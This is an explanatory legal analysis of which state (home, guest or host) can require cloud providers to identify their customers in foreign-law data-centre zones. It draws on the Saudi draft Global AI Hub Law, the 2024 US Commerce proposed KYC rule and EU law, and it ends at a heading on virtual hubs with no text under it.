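# Who must identify cloud customers in a data-centre zone governed by another state's law

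## Customer screening and data centres under foreign law

Cloud computing companies own data centres and rent out the machines inside them. Much of this trade is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processing, storage or network capacity and the customer runs its own choice of software on it. Governments increasingly want to know who these customers are, because a customer can launch a cyberattack or train an AI model with a rented machine just as well as with its own. A few governments have also begun to offer foreign-law zones, which are data centres, or marked-off parts of them, where another state's law applies. It is unclear which state can require the company running such a zone to identify its customers.

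That inquiry is usually called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It involves finding out and verifying who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, both before and while serving it.

### Why a provider may not know who is using its machines

To rent a server, a customer opens an account, gives a name, an email address and a means of payment, and orders machines through a web page or a program. The provider's software then carves its physical servers into virtual machines, or for large AI jobs hands over whole servers, and bills by the hour. The provider can measure how many chips are running, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. It generally does not see what the customer computes, and has usually promised not to look. (A company that runs an email service or a chatbot is in a different position, since it wrote the application and knows at least what the application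 does.)

This process does not require the provider to know much about the customer. A stolen card, or a genuine card in the name of a front company, is often enough to open a small account. Customers rarely use a credit card for a large order, such as a thousand AI chips for several months. Instead, the provider's sales staff negotiate a contract with a named company. But the provider cannot tell from the name who owns the company, let alone who logs in. The customer may also be a reseller that rents the computing power out to others, in which case the provider has no contract with the people who use its machines.

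Attackers rent servers so that their traffic comes from a reputable address in a country that raises no suspicion, and they can abandon the servers within hours. A person or company under sanctions can use a front to buy what no one may lawfully sell to them directly. A company that cannot lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips may be able to rent them abroad, without any chip crossing a border. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 aimed mainly at attackers, and its export-control rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets the renting of chips.

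KYC checks come from banking. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, and a year later it recommended that banks stop keeping anonymous accounts and identify their customers. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 led every bank to adopt a written procedure called the Customer Identification Program, and the 2024 proposal reuses that name.

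Customer screening works differently for cloud providers than for banks. A bank sees its customer's payments and can judge whether they fit the customer's stated business, whereas an IaaS provider sees mostly chip-hours and traffic volumes. Because the provider learns less once the account is open, it relies more on what it learned at the start. Mistakes are also harder to undo. A bank can freeze money still in an account, but a provider that cuts off a tenant cannot take back an AI model the tenant has already downloaded.

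### From the Estonian data embassy to commercial zones

A data centre is ordinarily subject to the law of the place where it stands, as a warehouse would be. States can agree to limit that, and the familiar case is the embassy. (Embassies are not foreign soil, though people often suppose so. The host state's law still applies there; its officers simply may not come in and enforce it.)

Estonia extended the idea to computers. According to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*, cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007. The country later looked for a place abroad to keep its most important data, and on 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg, which leases it dedicated space in a data centre. According to the Estonian government's description, e-Estonia's *data embassy*, the site holds backups and can run the state's most critical services.

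The treaty's text and an explanatory memorandum are in the bill file of Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). Luxembourg officials may enter the premises only with the approval of Estonia's representative, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. The premises are exempt from search and seizure. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and everything Estonia stores there counts as its state archives, which are also inviolable.

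Sources differ on whether this amounts to an embassy. Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), describes a one-off treaty regime that gives the centre diplomatic status. According to the Luxembourg memorandum, the privileges resemble those of a diplomatic mission, but the centre is not legally an embassy, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to the agreement, and no individual gains any immunity from it.

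The law firm Reed Smith defines a data embassy as a data centre located in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg does not fully meet that definition. It keeps Luxembourg's authorities out, but no article provides that Estonian law applies inside. The omission does little harm in practice, because Estonia owns the equipment, is the only user, and can bind its own officials by its own law wherever they work. The treaty also ties the premises to their stated purpose of hosting Estonian data, which would be hard to reconcile with renting machines to outsiders. The original data embassy therefore has no customers, so nobody had to decide who should identify them.

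Customers became involved when states began to offer data centres under foreign law as a business. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to encourage foreign parties to use and invest in cloud computing there. Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru writes in Internet Policy Review that Bahrain is the only country to have passed a data-embassy law. In 2021 Monaco followed Estonia in setting up a data embassy in Luxembourg. India has explored an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has looked at a site in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nighat distinguishes states that want protection for their own data from states, such as Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, that want to sell such protection to others.

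### The Saudi draft and its three hubs

Saudi Arabia's proposal is the most complete so far. The country's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST, 2025) published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. Despite its title, the draft regulates data centres, not AI. Its term for a foreign-law zone is "hub". According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub is either a whole data centre in the kingdom or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one. The draft provides for three types of hub.

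In a **private hub**, a foreign government hosts its own data and services for its sole use, under its own law and a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. This is the Estonian model with an explicit statement of which law applies.

In an **extended hub**, a company runs the site under the law of a foreign state that has made such an agreement, and hosts data and services for itself or its subscribers. The draft calls the foreign state in both models the "guest country".

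In a **virtual hub**, a service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia hosts its customers' content under the law of a "designated foreign state". That state needs Saudi approval but not necessarily a bilateral agreement. It must also be where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

Lawyers who summarised the draft disagree about whom the extended hub would serve. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, says it would host data for the guest country, with a company only managing the site. On that reading, the hub would have no outside tenants and would raise the screening question no more than Luxembourg does. Clyde & Co say the company would host data for itself or its own subscribers. CST's announcement supports Clyde & Co, since it presents the extended and virtual models as aimed at large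 AI and cloud companies that would host their worldwide customers in the kingdom. CST issued the draft, so its account of the models' purpose deserves more weight than an outside summary. On that account, the purpose of two of the three types of hub is to rent to outside customers.

The draft is not yet law, as far as the published record shows. The international law firm CMS describes it as a draft that is not in force in its guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and Internet Policy Review still referred to it as a draft on 27 August 2026. According to Reed Smith, the law would come into force sixty days after its publication in the official gazette. The rules for Saudi hubs are therefore only proposals and may change in the final text.

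### Three states with a claim

The operator (the company that runs the data centre or sells computing power in it) will check customers' identities whichever state writes the rule, because it deals with them directly. The open questions are which state's rule it must follow, which regulator may inspect its records, and who can punish it for accepting a customer it should have refused.

One candidate is the **home state**, under whose law the operator is organised, or its parent company if the rule is based on the parent. The home state has authority over the company itself. It can fine the parent, and a cloud company with sites in twenty countries could follow one procedure in all of them. But its inspectors have no right to enter a building on another state's territory. The passports and ownership records it wants the operator to collect may also be personal data under the law that applies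 in the zone, which may restrict sending them abroad.

The **guest state** seems the natural choice to be responsible for customer identification because its law applies inside the zone. For extended hubs, the Saudi draft strengthens this case. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) notes that the guest country must ensure its operators comply with the rules. However, the obligations that Pinsent Masons list for extended hubs concern data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services, and do not mention customer identification by name. If the guest state's own statutes do not require cloud companies to identify their customers, its law creates no such duty in the zone. The guest state also has no police or company registry there, and may have no connection with the operator or the tenant apart from the agreement.

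That leaves the **host state**, on whose territory the zone stands. It controls the land, the electricity supply and the permission to operate. An attack launched from the zone will appear to come from its territory, so it has obvious reasons to want a list of tenants. But it promises investors that it will limit how far its own law applies in the zone, and the more it insists on knowing who rents what, the less they will value that promise.

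If all three states insist on customer checks, the operator must check the same tenant several times, against different lists and with different definitions of an owner, and may find that one state forbids what another requires. If each state assumes that another is responsible, nobody checks. This gap seems more likely to go unnoticed than the overlap, because an operator will complain about three sets of obligations but has little reason to complain about having none.

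### The example zone

An invented case makes the question concrete. None of the companies in it exists, and no such zone has opened.

The site is near Riyadh, so Saudi Arabia is the host state. The guest state is a member of the European Union. The operator is a Saudi-incorporated subsidiary of a US cloud company, so its home state could be Saudi Arabia, where it is incorporated, or the United States, where its parent is incorporated. This part of the example resembles real plans. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), Amazon Web Services expects to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026, and plans with HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to add up to 50 megawatts of capacity by 2028.

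The tenant is a company in Singapore. This fixes the type of hub. In a virtual hub the tenant would bring the law of its own domicile, Singapore, so a zone in which an EU member's law applies to this tenant has to be an extended one. (There is a wrinkle here, since Pinsent Masons speak of foreign operators in extended hubs. The example assumes that the Saudi subsidiary of a foreign company qualifies.)

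The tenant rents 1,000 H100 chips, AI processors that the US company Nvidia released in 2022. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month. That is roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, though far less than the leading models of 2026 require. The order is large enough for a negotiated contract, but a big cloud company would not find it remarkable.

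A company headquartered in China owns 60 percent of the tenant, and one individual owns 40 percent of that Chinese company. The individual therefore indirectly owns 24 percent of the tenant (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24). The contract needs to show only the Singapore company's name. The operator has to ask who the tenant's shareholders are to learn of the Chinese majority owner, and then ask who that owner's shareholders are to learn of the individual.

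## Which operators the 2024 US proposed rule would cover

The operator in the example zone has a US parent, so the US Department of Commerce could plausibly require customer checks there. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The rule has not taken effect, but its definitions are detailed enough to work out which operators in a foreign-law zone it would bind.

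### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The proposal goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It required the Department of Commerce to propose regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify who their foreign customers are. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce notice that contains the proposal, says that foreign attackers rented US servers to steal data or spy, then moved quickly to other rented servers. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers' identities, which left US investigators with no one who could identify the attackers. Commerce asked the public for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments.

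President Biden issued a second order, Executive Order 14110 on AI, on 30 October 2023. It required Commerce to make US providers responsible for customer checks by their foreign resellers, and to require a report whenever a foreign customer rents computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce covered both orders in one proposal, which it published on 29 January 2024, and took comments until 29 April.

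President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the proposed reports on AI training. The central duty to verify foreign customers rests on Order 13984, which still stands. Commerce cited Order 14110 for the reseller duty, but Order 13984 already required Commerce to cover any foreign person acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee. Commerce could probably keep resellers in a final rule if it rewrote the justification.

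No final rule has followed, as far as the published record shows. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists no step after the comment period closed. The current regulatory agenda, the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the twelve months to the end of October. The accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists three priorities for the bureau that wrote the proposal: a new framework for AI exports, a procedure for copper tariffs and looser export controls on drones.

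A law firm's summary of the agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the customer-identification rule among Commerce's planned, postponed, completed or withdrawn actions. It does list a postponed rule on "certain transactions involving data centers", but groups it with rules on technology from foreign adversaries, so it probably concerns something else. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade and may leave some out, so the omission is weak evidence. The proposal looks dormant, since Commerce has not finished it and there is no sign that it has formally withdrawn it.

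On 26 June 2026 the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), current law generally forbids companies to give customer content or records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicion takes a legal risk. The bill would remove that risk and leave reporting voluntary.

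Moolenaar described the bill differently, saying in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it will "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. Neither press release describes such a requirement outside that quotation, and both present the bill as a way to let companies report what they notice. On that description, it could not replace the 2024 proposed rule, because a provider that has never asked who owns its tenant will seldom have a suspicion to report.

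### What makes a provider and a product American

The 2024 proposed rule would require "each U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products" to have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), as US banks do. An operator would therefore have this duty only if it is a US provider renting out a US product. Section 7.301 defines both terms, and its full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and proposals, under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

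A US provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. "US person" includes US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under US law, "including foreign branches". Whether a company outside the United States is a US person therefore depends on where it is incorporated, not on who owns it. A Delaware company qualifies even if its owner is Saudi, but a US-owned Saudi company does not.

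A US product is an IaaS product that a US person owns, or one that is "operated within the territory of the United States". Either condition is enough, so machines near Riyadh can supply a US product if a US person owns the product. The wording is awkward because nobody owns a service such as IaaS in the way they own a server. The definition leaves open whether the owner of the hardware, the software or the business counts, which matters when different companies own them, as is often the case in corporate groups.

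The definition of IaaS is broad, covering both services whose customers share a physical machine and services that give one customer the whole machine. The 1,000 chips in the example zone clearly qualify. A landlord that rents only floor space and electricity to tenants who install their own servers probably does not offer IaaS. The Department of Commerce explained that the definition is meant for services in which the customer does not manage the underlying hardware, and these tenants would manage all of it.

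The difference between a branch and a subsidiary matters most for zones. A branch is a part of the company located abroad. It has no separate legal existence, so the contracts it signs bind the company. A subsidiary is a separate company, formed under local law, whose shares the parent owns. The two can run identical data centres with the same staff and brand name, and customers may never notice which they are dealing with.

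Commerce included branches in the text of § 7.301. In the preamble, the explanation printed ahead of the rule, it wrote that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider "is not considered to be" a US provider. Foreign subsidiaries would fall outside the rule even without that sentence, because a company formed under Saudi law and located in Saudi Arabia, for example, meets no part of the definition of a US person. The law firm Kelley Drye reads the proposal the same way in *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

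Commerce excluded foreign subsidiaries at the request of companies and others that commented in 2021. They argued that Order 13984 concerns threats from US cloud products, and that a rule on foreign subsidiaries' products would go beyond it. This is a reasonable argument about how much authority the president had delegated, but it does not show that subsidiaries are safer. An attacker can use a server in Riyadh equally well whichever company in the group owns it. There is also no general bar on US rules for foreign subsidiaries. US sanctions on Iran, for example, bind foreign companies that US persons own or control.

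### Four operators in one zone

Suppose that four operators each run a hall in the same Saudi zone and rent similar machines to similar tenants.

The first is a branch of a US cloud company. It meets both tests because it is part of a US person and the company owns what it rents out. The company would need a CIP that covers the branch's foreign customers, and in Riyadh nearly all of the branch's customers would be foreign. It would also have to certify the programme to Commerce every year and provide a copy within ten days of a request.

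The second is the operator in the example zone, the Saudi-incorporated subsidiary of a US company. It is not a US person, so it would have no duty under the proposed rule. This assumes that the subsidiary owns its machines and signs the contracts with its tenants, as it does in the example. Other arrangements could change the result. If the US parent signed the contract with the Singapore tenant and the subsidiary only looked after the building, the parent, which is a US person, would be offering the product.

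A subtler possibility is that the parent owns and runs the machines, and the subsidiary buys capacity from it to sell on. The subsidiary might then be a foreign reseller, which the proposed rule defines as a foreign person that has an IaaS account in order to provide the service to a third party. An account is any "formal business relationship" for supplying IaaS in which the parties record the transactions, and the definition has no exception for companies in the same group. One could object that Commerce meant to leave subsidiaries alone. But it excluded them only from the term "provider", so the wording supports treating such a subsidiary as a reseller. (A subsidiary that leased bare hardware from its parent and managed it alone would be in a different position, since it would be renting equipment and not a cloud service.)

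The third operator is a Saudi company that buys capacity from a US cloud company and resells it. Commerce would regulate it indirectly, through its supplier. Under § 7.303 of the proposed rule, the US supplier must ensure that each foreign reseller has a written CIP, collect information about that CIP, and report on it to Commerce every year. If evidence shows that a reseller has failed to maintain or apply its CIP, the supplier must take steps to close the account. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem. A Saudi reseller with no US owner, staff or office would therefore have to check its customers to a US standard or lose its supply.

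That mechanism requires a US provider in the chain. If the Saudi company buys the same capacity from the US company's Saudi subsidiary, which owns its machines, no US provider is reselling anything through the subsidiary, and § 7.303 does not apply. The proposed rule is also inconsistent about what a reseller must do after it opens an account. Section 7.303(b) requires resellers to meet the provisions on periodically rechecking customer information, but § 7.302(c) omits those provisions. Commerce would need to settle which applies to a tenant that rents chips for a year, since its owners might change in that time.

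The fourth operator is a Saudi company with its own machines. The proposed rule does not cover it because it is not a US person and does not resell a US product. Its chips may well be American, but their origin matters only under US export controls.

| Operator in the Saudi zone | Would the 2024 proposed rule reach it? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of a US company | Yes, directly | A US person is an entity organised under US law, "including foreign branches" |
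| Saudi subsidiary of a US company, with its own machines (the example zone) | No | A foreign subsidiary "is not considered to be" a US provider |
| Saudi company reselling a US company's cloud capacity | Yes, through its US supplier | The supplier "must ensure" that the reseller "maintains and implements a written CIP" |
| Saudi company with its own machines | No | Its product is neither "owned by any United States person" nor "operated within the territory of the United States" |

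The Saudi draft law further narrows the first row by requiring the service provider in a virtual hub to be incorporated in Saudi Arabia, which rules out a branch. A US company could therefore come directly under the proposed rule in an extended hub, but in a virtual hub it would have to work through a Saudi company, and the US rule would apply only if that company resold US capacity. In the example zone, the United States, as the parent's home state, would not itself have required the operator to identify its customers.

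### The dispute over scope

Most of the argument about the proposal's reach concerned the services it covers. In 2021, many commenters had asked the Department of Commerce to define US providers as broadly as possible, to catch the most malicious activity. Others wanted a narrow definition that would spare companies selling finished applications or software platforms. Commerce chose a wide definition of the product, explaining that this would let the rule apply to a broad range of services that foreign attackers could use against the United States.

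The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud companies, data centres, web hosts and domain-name businesses, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. It complained that the phrase "software that is not predefined" was unclear and might extend to blogging platforms and online storage. It also pointed out a contradiction in Commerce's statement that the definition covers content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, since customers cannot run their own programs on these networks.

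The coalition has the stronger case, but its objection matters little for the example tenant. A company that rents 1,000 AI chips can install whatever software it likes, so its order would count as IaaS even under a narrow definition. The vagueness would matter to a US branch in the zone that also delivered web pages or ran private networks for its customers, because it could not tell which customers it had to check.

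The coalition also complained that US companies would end up collecting information from every American customer, because a provider that must verify foreign customers first has to find out who is foreign. This complaint is much weaker outside the United States, since few customers in a Saudi zone, for example, would be American.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also warned that the rule would drive customers away from US companies. A tenant that disliked the US branch's questions could rent instead from the Saudi company with its own machines in the same zone. Checks could also cost more than Commerce assumed. As the coalition reports it, Commerce estimated 20 minutes and 39 dollars per check, whereas banks in a 2022 survey spent between 500 and 4,500 dollars on a review. But because the rule would exclude subsidiaries, US companies could incorporate locally and compete on equal terms,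 which would protect their business but undermine the rule's purpose.

There is a separate dispute over whether the checks would stop attackers. The coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in September 2023 that identity checks under Order 13984 would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and could cause friction with US allies. However, the committee was considering a scheme that collected national identification information, and Commerce left national identification numbers out of its 2024 proposal as too burdensome. The committee may still be right, since a determined attacker can hide behind a front company, but it had not assessed the proposal, which Commerce published four months later.

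Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were more favourable. Their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* called customer identification an important step despite its limitations. They wanted Commerce to delay monitoring AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. They recommended this only for AI models, but the table suggests that it applies to customer identification too. If Saudi Arabia or the guest state had a similar rule, a tenant could not avoid the check by moving to the subsidiary or to the neighbouring Saudi company.

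### If the United States were the guest state

If the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia and became the guest state of an extended hub, rather than a home state as in the cases so far, US law would apply inside the hub. The proposed rule would still not cover the subsidiary or the Saudi company with its own machines, unless the zone itself counted as part of the United States. Two phrases in § 7.301 are relevant to whether it would.

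The more important phrase is "operated within the territory of the United States", from the definition of a US product. One could argue that a building under US law is US territory for the purposes of a US regulation. The rule exists so that investigators can find out who rented a server, and they need to know this in a US-law zone as much as in Virginia. If the argument succeeded, the rule would cover every operator in the zone, because each one's product would be a US product and each operator would be a person "located in the United States", and so a US person.

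The opposite reading is that the zone remains Saudi territory and that Saudi Arabia has only agreed to let another state's law apply in a building there. Even an embassy is not foreign soil, and a commercial data centre has a weaker claim than an embassy. The first reading would also exempt some of the foreign users the rule is meant to identify. A foreign engineer working inside the zone would be "located in the United States" and so a US person. If that engineer opened an account alone, the operator would not have to verify it.

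The other phrase comes from the definition of "foreign jurisdiction", which covers countries, subnational territories and regions "other than those subject to the civil or military jurisdiction of the United States". A US-law zone has a somewhat better chance of counting as American under this wording, because a place can be under US jurisdiction without being US territory. At the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, for example, a 1903 lease gives the United States complete jurisdiction and control, while Cuba keeps ultimate sovereignty.

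The exclusion could apply if the agreement with Saudi Arabia gave US courts and agencies authority over the zone. Using US law there would not be enough, because a Saudi court can decide a dispute under US law without putting the parties under US jurisdiction. But it is doubtful that a single data centre is a "region". If it is not, the definition treats it as part of Saudi Arabia, which is plainly a foreign jurisdiction.

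The duty to have a CIP depends on the definitions of provider and product, where the relevant word is "territory", so a clear answer on "foreign jurisdiction" would not decide who has to check customers. In AGORA's text, "foreign jurisdiction" matters for a description of foreign business that providers send to Commerce, and for restrictions that Commerce could order against customers from a particular country. Because Commerce used "territory" in one definition and the broader "jurisdiction" in another, a court would probably assume that the words mean different things. The wording therefore supports the second reading, under which a US-law zone in Saudi Arabia is not US territory and the results in the table do not change.

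An agreement that applied all US regulations in the zone would not help, because the rule would keep its own definitions and still bind only US providers of US products. The rule would have even less effect in a virtual hub under US law, because the tenants would be companies domiciled or incorporated in the United States. Many of them would be US persons, and an operator would have to verify such a tenant only if it had a foreign beneficial owner, meaning a foreign individual who substantially controls it or holds at least a quarter of it.

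Applying US law in its zone would not be enough for the United States to have every tenant identified. It could also write a duty to identify tenants into its agreement with Saudi Arabia, covering operators of any nationality. Or it could admit only companies organised under US law, which would still be US persons when operating in Riyadh.

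## What the guest state and the host state can require

Under the US proposal of 2024, the operator in the example zone would have no duty to identify its tenants, because it is a Saudi subsidiary. Only the guest state (an EU member) or the host state (Saudi Arabia) could impose one. What either could require depends largely on the Saudi draft Global AI Hub Law, which deals mainly with control over data. The lawyers who summarised the draft report no article on identifying customers.

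### The Saudi rules a zone would displace

CST, the regulator that published the draft, regulates ordinary cloud providers near Riyadh. Version 4 of its cloud regulations replaced an older Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework, according to CST's *Approval on the Update of the Cloud Computing Service Provisioning Regulations*. Providers must register with CST, which puts them in class A, B or C. The class determines which kinds of data they may handle and which sectors they may serve, according to Morgan Lewis' *Saudi Arabia Cloud Compliance Part 1* (2026). Government agencies' data must stay in the kingdom, with narrow exceptions, and hosting a financial institution's data abroad requires the Saudi Central Bank's approval. A provider therefore has to know whether its customer is a ministry or a bank, but for these purposes it does not have to know who owns a private company.

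Registration mostly concerns the provider. CST's *Registration Guide in the Qualifying Category for Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2023) describes a one-year entry route for companies that do not yet meet the requirements of a full class. The applicant must describe its services, name its data centre and state whether it owns or rents it, meet the national cybersecurity controls, and submit a plan for reaching a full class. None of the guide's requirements concerns the identity of customers. This is only modest evidence, because a registration guide need not repeat everything in the regulations, but Morgan Lewis' overview does not mention customer identification either.

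The regulations may not cover a foreign tenant. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Korean IT Expansion in Saudi Arabia*, they apply to cloud services for subscribers in Saudi Arabia, and their exact scope is hard to assess. The older framework, whose text is in the legal database CYRILLA, had a separate clause for content and data in Saudi data centres, wherever the customer lived. According to the firm's *Saudi Arabia’s cloud computing regulatory framework 2.0*, the duties that applied to such customers' data concerned major security breaches, the removal of unlawful content and the notification of cybercrimes. These duties all depended on what happened on the machines, and a provider could meet them without knowing who its customer was.

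The older framework also restricted what foreign regulators could obtain. Simmons & Simmons' *Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework (CCRF) in Saudi Arabia* explains that a provider could not give subscriber data to a third party unless Saudi law required it. If version 4 keeps that restriction, an ordinary Saudi provider cannot hand over a customer's file just because a US or European agency asks for it. A foreign-law zone might therefore make it easier for some foreign authorities to obtain customer files. It would replace little screening, since ordinary Saudi cloud regulation seems to require very little.

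### Private and extended hubs

Articles 3 to 8 of the draft cover the three types of hub in turn. Article 9 covers termination, and Article 10 assigns supervision to a "competent authority" that the Council of Ministers would choose. The table combines the accounts of Al Tamimi & Company, O'Connell and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
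|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's, at least for hosted data | The designated foreign state's, at least for customer content |
| Who answers for compliance | The guest country | The operator, whose compliance the guest country must ensure | The service provider |
| Who may demand records | The guest country | The guest country; Saudi powers depend on the agreements | The designated state's courts and authorities, for customer content |
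| What Saudi authorities keep | Emergency entry, termination | Approval of the operator, termination, probably emergency entry | Approval of the provider, action against harmful acts, termination |

Saudi Arabia would have less access to a private hub than to any other type of hub. According to Pinsent Masons, the immunities would cover the hub's staff, premises, communications, data and "technology stack", within limits set by the bilateral agreement. O'Connell writes that Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, adds cybersecurity threats, which could include an attack launched from the site. But a right to enter in an emergency does not obviously include a right to read the hub's records, and Singh describes the data in a private hub as inviolable.

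If both the premises and the records are immune, the host state cannot check the customer files. This does little harm in a private hub or in Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, where a known government is the only user. In a commercial hub, the same immunity would prevent the host from inspecting the list of tenants. Passport copies and ownership charts that the operator kept on a server in the hall might be as well protected as the tenants' own data.

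According to Al Tamimi & Company, the provisions on private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS finds the draft unclear on whether the privileges carry over, and Singh expects only limited privileges. If they do carry over, a bilateral agreement that doesn't mention customer files could protect those files from Saudi inspectors even if neither government intended it. The two states could prevent this by excluding the operator's customer records from the immunity.

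Clyde & Co and EnterpriseAM also disagree about which law binds the operator of an extended hub. Clyde & Co write that the guest state's law governs the operator's services. According to EnterpriseAM's *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, the operator would manage the hub in compliance with Saudi law, and the guest state's law would cover the hosted data. If EnterpriseAM are right, Saudi Arabia could change its ordinary cloud regulations to require the operator in the example zone to identify its tenants. If Clyde & Co are right, Saudi Arabia would probably need the guest state's agreement to impose that requirement.

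Al Tamimi & Company report a provision under which operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the extended hub unless specifically exempted. This may narrow the disagreement, and it matters a great deal for customer checks because they can be done outside a data hall. If the operator's sales staff negotiate with the Singapore tenant from an office in central Riyadh and keep the contract and ownership papers on computers there, a Saudi rule could require the office to identify the tenant, even if the machines in the data hall were under the EU member's law. The operator could object that the sale is part of the hub's services, so the bilateral agreement would have to say what those services include.

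According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, an extended hub needs an agreement between the operator and Saudi Arabia's competent authority as well as one with the guest country. Unless the bilateral agreement forbade it, the authority could make customer identification a condition of the operator's agreement, whichever state's law governs the hosted data. This would be easier than changing the law.

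### Whether EU law would supply a duty

Even if the guest state's law governs the operator, that law might not require it to identify cloud customers. Nils Rauer of Pinsent Masons suggested that a Saudi hub could import the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Act and the AI Act. None of these requires an IaaS provider to find out who owns its customers. The GDPR regulates the handling of personal data, and the Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. The AI Act's duties for the largest models fall on the companies that develop the models, not those that rent out the chips.

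Other EU laws require some businesses to identify their customers. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, makes companies that register internet domain names collect and verify their customers' details. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify their traders. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks, estate agents and many other businesses to identify beneficial owners, but it does not cover IaaS providers. NIS2 does cover them, but it requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents, not to verify who their tenants are. EU law therefore imposes no general duty to identify the tenant in the example zone, though the member state could have a stricter national law or pass one before signing the agreement.

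Even a suitable law might be worded so that it does not apply in Riyadh. NIS2 covers companies that provide services or carry out activities "within the Union", which raises the same difficulty as the word "territory" in the US proposal. Article 3(3) of the GDPR, however, extends the regulation to places outside the EU where a member state's law applies under public international law, such as embassies. An extended hub created by treaty fits that wording reasonably well, although the legislators were probably not thinking of commercial data centres.

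The example zone could therefore have strict data-protection law and no screening law, which would make voluntary checks somewhat harder. The GDPR requires a legal basis for handling personal data, such as the passport of the individual who indirectly owns 24 percent of the tenant. A legal obligation can be that basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law. An operator that checked owners because its US parent or Saudi Arabia required it would need another basis, most likely its "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the individual's. Preventing misuse of its machines is a strong interest, so the check would probably be lawful, but the operator would still have to justify how much data it collected and how long it kept the data.

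Article 48 of the GDPR could also obstruct Saudi requests for the file. Under it, a non-EU authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though other legal grounds for the transfer may exist. The bilateral agreement for the hub could meet this requirement if it covered customer records. If it covered only hosted data and immunities, the operator could reasonably refuse to treat a Saudi order as binding.

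If India were the guest state, it could draw on directions that its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued in April 2022. These require data centres and cloud providers to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, their purpose in hiring the service and their "ownership pattern", and to keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions do not set out a method for tracing owners through several companies, but an operator that followed them would at least have to ask the Singapore tenant who its shareholders are. The agreement would still have to extend the directions to an operator in Saudi Arabia whose tenants were not Indian.

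A guest state without such a law has only an arguable duty to introduce checks. According to Pinsent Masons, the guest state would have to guarantee that operators in an extended hub follow international best practice in areas including cybersecurity. Customer identification might count as such practice, since the US proposal treats it as a defence against cyberattacks. But cybersecurity standards mostly concern protecting a provider's systems and its customers' data, so an operator penalised for not tracing a tenant's owners could fairly object that no rule required it to.

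### Whose law governs the check in a virtual hub

In a virtual hub, the law of the customer's own state applies to the customer's content. It is less clear whether this law also determines what the provider must find out about the customer.

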